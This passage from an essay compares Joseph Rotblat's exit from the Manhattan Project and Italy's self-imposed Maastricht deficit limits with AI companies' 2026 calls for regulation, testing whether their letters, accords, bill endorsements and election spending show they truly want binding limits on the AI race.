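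When Joseph Rotblat decided to leave the Manhattan Project, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secret of the bomb. Rotblat could show that much of the file was invented, but he had to promise not to tell his colleagues why he was going. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, he was the only scientist to leave the project for moral reasons.

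Many of the others had also joined mainly because of Germany. Rotblat reports that those who stayed despite qualms most often gave scientific curiosity as their reason. They wanted to see whether the calculations were right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly, and some feared for their careers. Most, he writes, had no moral scruples and left others to decide how their work would be used.

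The Manhattan Project scientists' decision to stay does not prove that their fear of Germany had been a pretext, since people can join a project for one good reason and stay for another. The argument about Japan was at least a serious one. But it was a new argument, and it was a justification rather than a plea of compulsion, because Japan was not about to build a bomb. Curiosity was neither a justification nor a plea of compulsion. A scientist who said in 1942 that only the German bomb made him do this work should have been able to say what he would do if there were no German bomb. An AI executive could answer the same question about China in advance. Anthropic has partly done so by promising to delay a dangerous model if it has a significant lead.

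Rotblat did not think that leaving proved him a better man than those who stayed, and forty years later he wrote that he could not guarantee he would behave differently if a similar situation arose.

### Italy arranges to be forced

Some governments want the compulsion they complain about. Italians call it the *vincolo esterno*, or external constraint. In 1992 Italy signed the Maastricht Treaty, which required any country that wanted to adopt the common currency to cut its budget deficit to 3 per cent of national income. Italy's deficit was then around 10 per cent. Italy's treasury minister, Guido Carli, who helped negotiate the treaty, wrote in his memoirs that Europe offered another way to solve problems that Italy had failed to solve through its own government and parliament.

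In 1996 Romano Prodi's government announced a special "tax for Europe", and Italy's deficit fell from about 7 per cent that year to under 3 per cent in 1997. Ministers could truthfully tell taxpayers that Europe required the lower deficit, but Italy had asked for that requirement, partly so that ministers could cite it. Prodi's treasury minister, Carlo Azeglio Ciampi, had been governor of the central bank when Italy signed the Maastricht Treaty, so he could not claim to have merely inherited it.

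Italy's leaders tied their own hands, in a treaty that parliament ratified, whereas the necessity that Sartre's settlers maintained tied other people's hands for the settlers' own profit. The leaders may well have been right, if the alternative was a debt that grew until lenders refused to finance it. In a 1989 referendum, 88 per cent of voters had supported a stronger European Parliament, but supporting Europe in general is not the same as agreeing to a particular tax or pension cut. Someone who arranges to be constrained has to defend the arrangement on its merits, and cannot offer it as an excuse.

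Carli wanted protection from his own country's parties and voters, while the potters wanted it from one another. When AI companies ask governments to regulate them, it is worth finding out which kind of protection they want.

### What AI companies have asked for

The letter "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, is the nearest AI equivalent of the potters' memorial. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed it, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to The Decoder's summary, they argued that every company and every country faces pressure not to slow down on its own, much as the potters had argued that nobody could stop alone.

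OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the open letter from frontier lab employees, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman says he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development with White House officials, and that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language. Both companies had already called in June for international arrangements that could slow AI down. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* quotes OpenAI's hope for "coordinated action, including slowing frontier development when needed".

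The potters asked for a limit, though, while the AI employees' letter asks for help developing the means to impose one and doesn't call for a pause. This is partly because the potters had an easier problem. Parliament already had factory inspectors, whereas a laboratory's speed is hard to verify from abroad. Someone who wanted a limit would have to begin with the tools, but someone who only wanted to sound responsible for a few years while the tools were being developed could make the same request.

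The Internet Governance Project (2026) calls Anthropic's position incoherent, because an international agreement would need China, which Anthropic wants to deny advanced chips. This goes too far, since the United States negotiated limits on nuclear missiles with the Soviet Union while restricting what technology its companies could sell there. But the objection points to a useful distinction between rules that bind the speaker and rules that bind only his competitors. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that in July Amodei called for mandatory safety testing and for tighter controls on chips for China. Mandatory testing would bind Anthropic too, so his support for it is evidence that Anthropic wants release from the race. His support for chip controls is not, though there may be other reasons to favor them.

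By the same standard, the White House accord of 29 September 2026 is weak evidence that AI companies are trying to end the compulsion they plead. Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed it. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The Staffordshire owners had rejected such remedies because they depend on every firm's goodwill, and the richer firms in Blackburn showed how that could fail. A company that says competition makes unilateral restraint impossible should not be satisfied with an agreement that a competitor can drop without legal penalty. The accord would be worse than nothing if Congress treated it as a reason not to legislate.

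OpenAI had called for mandatory national safety rules earlier that month, which is closer to what the potters did. A national law would stop Anthropic and Google from undercutting OpenAI, but it would not stop a Chinese company. The value of such a call depends on how the company responds when a legislator proposes a particular rule. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic already published such a plan, so the law mostly made its competitors do the same. OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with certain federal or European arrangements instead. That might spare companies duplicate paperwork, or it might let them choose the weakest rule, depending on which arrangements count.

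Backing for another Californian bill, SB 813, is harder to interpret. As introduced in 2025, it would have let state-approved private bodies certify developers who met their safety standards, and certification would have given a developer a defence against some lawsuits over injuries its AI caused. A company that supports this accepts inspection in return for legal protection. Certification would be voluntary, so a careless rival could forgo it and lose only that protection. The bill could therefore reward careful firms, but it would not stop careless ones, and someone who pleads compulsion says he needs them to be stopped.

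Anthropic's and OpenAI's promises to admit embedded evaluators do not bind their rivals either. But Anthropic made its promise without waiting for anyone else, so it cannot blame competition if it later delays or narrows the evaluators' access.

### Money in the midterms

The companies and their leaders also funded opposite sides of the debate over regulation in the American elections of November 2026. Leading the Future, a network of political action committees that campaigned for lighter regulation, raised $125 million from donors who included the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Its rival, Public First Action, which supports more government oversight, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

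Their most direct contest was a Democratic primary in Manhattan, where Alex Bores, a state legislator who had written New York's AI safety law, was running for Congress. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports that Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat him and Public First spent $15 million to help him. He lost. Public First backed seventeen congressional candidates in November, and ten won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53. Leading the Future won forty-one of forty-eight races, but many of its candidates held safe seats.

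Leading the Future does not claim to oppose all regulation. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* quotes its strategist as saying that it backs candidates who understand "the need for a national regulatory framework". Such a framework could in principle be the better remedy for a race among American companies. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* describes the main dispute between the groups as whether one federal system should override state laws. But a federal law that overrode New York's and California's rules and required almost nothing itself would leave every company under as much competitive pressure as before.

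Brockman's donations are the hardest to reconcile with OpenAI's position. He and his wife gave the money themselves, and a company's president may disagree with its policy. But the money helped defeat the author of a binding safety law in June, the month OpenAI called for a way to slow AI development. In September, when OpenAI asked for mandatory national rules, Brockman backed out of giving a further $25 million, according to a *New York Times* report cited in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. He may have changed his mind, or noticed how unpopular the industry had become. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that by the general election both networks had largely stopped supporting candidates directly.

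### How the test can mislead

Asking for regulation can cost a company little. Suppose a safety law would cost it $500 million a year, and its endorsement raises the chance that the law passes from 4 per cent to 5. On average the endorsement costs it $5 million a year, which it may earn back in goodwill. A company can therefore endorse a law it would hate to see passed, as long as it doesn't expect the law to pass. Donations are better evidence of what a company wants, because it loses the money whatever happens. Anthropic's $40 million shows that it wanted those candidates to win, but not that its reasons were the ones it gave.

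A large company may also want a rule because it hurts small rivals. If an annual safety audit costs $10 million, a company with $20 billion in sales spends 0.05 per cent of its sales on it, while a start-up with $20 million in sales spends half. The potters may have had this motive too, since the owners of large works could more easily afford new machinery to replace children, but that doesn't show they were wrong about the children. A more practical test is whom the rule covers. SB 53 places its main duties on developers with annual revenues above $500 million, so Anthropic cannot have supported it in order to burden start-ups with paperwork. The suspicion would be stronger for a rule that applied to every company but that only the largest could afford to follow.

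Opposition to a rule can also be sincere. An executive may think that a bill would add paperwork without making anyone safer, or that it would slow American companies but not Chinese ones. Lobbyists often give the second reason, whether or not they believe it. An executive who objects that the bill is badly written should be able to describe a better one that would still burden his own company. If he objects because of China, he should support an international agreement that would bind China too, and he has little reason to oppose a rule that only makes companies publish their safety plans, since that barely slows them down.

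The test also does not apply to people who never pleaded compulsion. Andreessen wrote in a 2023 manifesto that slowing AI down would cost lives. Mark Zuckerberg's chief scientist at Meta signed the pacing letter, but on the same day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, Zuckerberg complained that his rivals' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Like Trump, both men may be badly wrong, but when they oppose limits they are acting on their stated belief that building AI quickly is good, not making excuses.

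Applying the test equally to everyone would be unfair. Steinbeck's tractor driver could have written to his congressman about farm credit, but we can infer almost nothing from his silence about whether he wanted to plough up his neighbour's yard. Loeser risked his life. An engineer at an AI company can sign a letter, and 1,200 of them did, but most cannot pay for an election campaign or admit an evaluator to the building. Their companies' heads can do both, so their failure to try counts for more.
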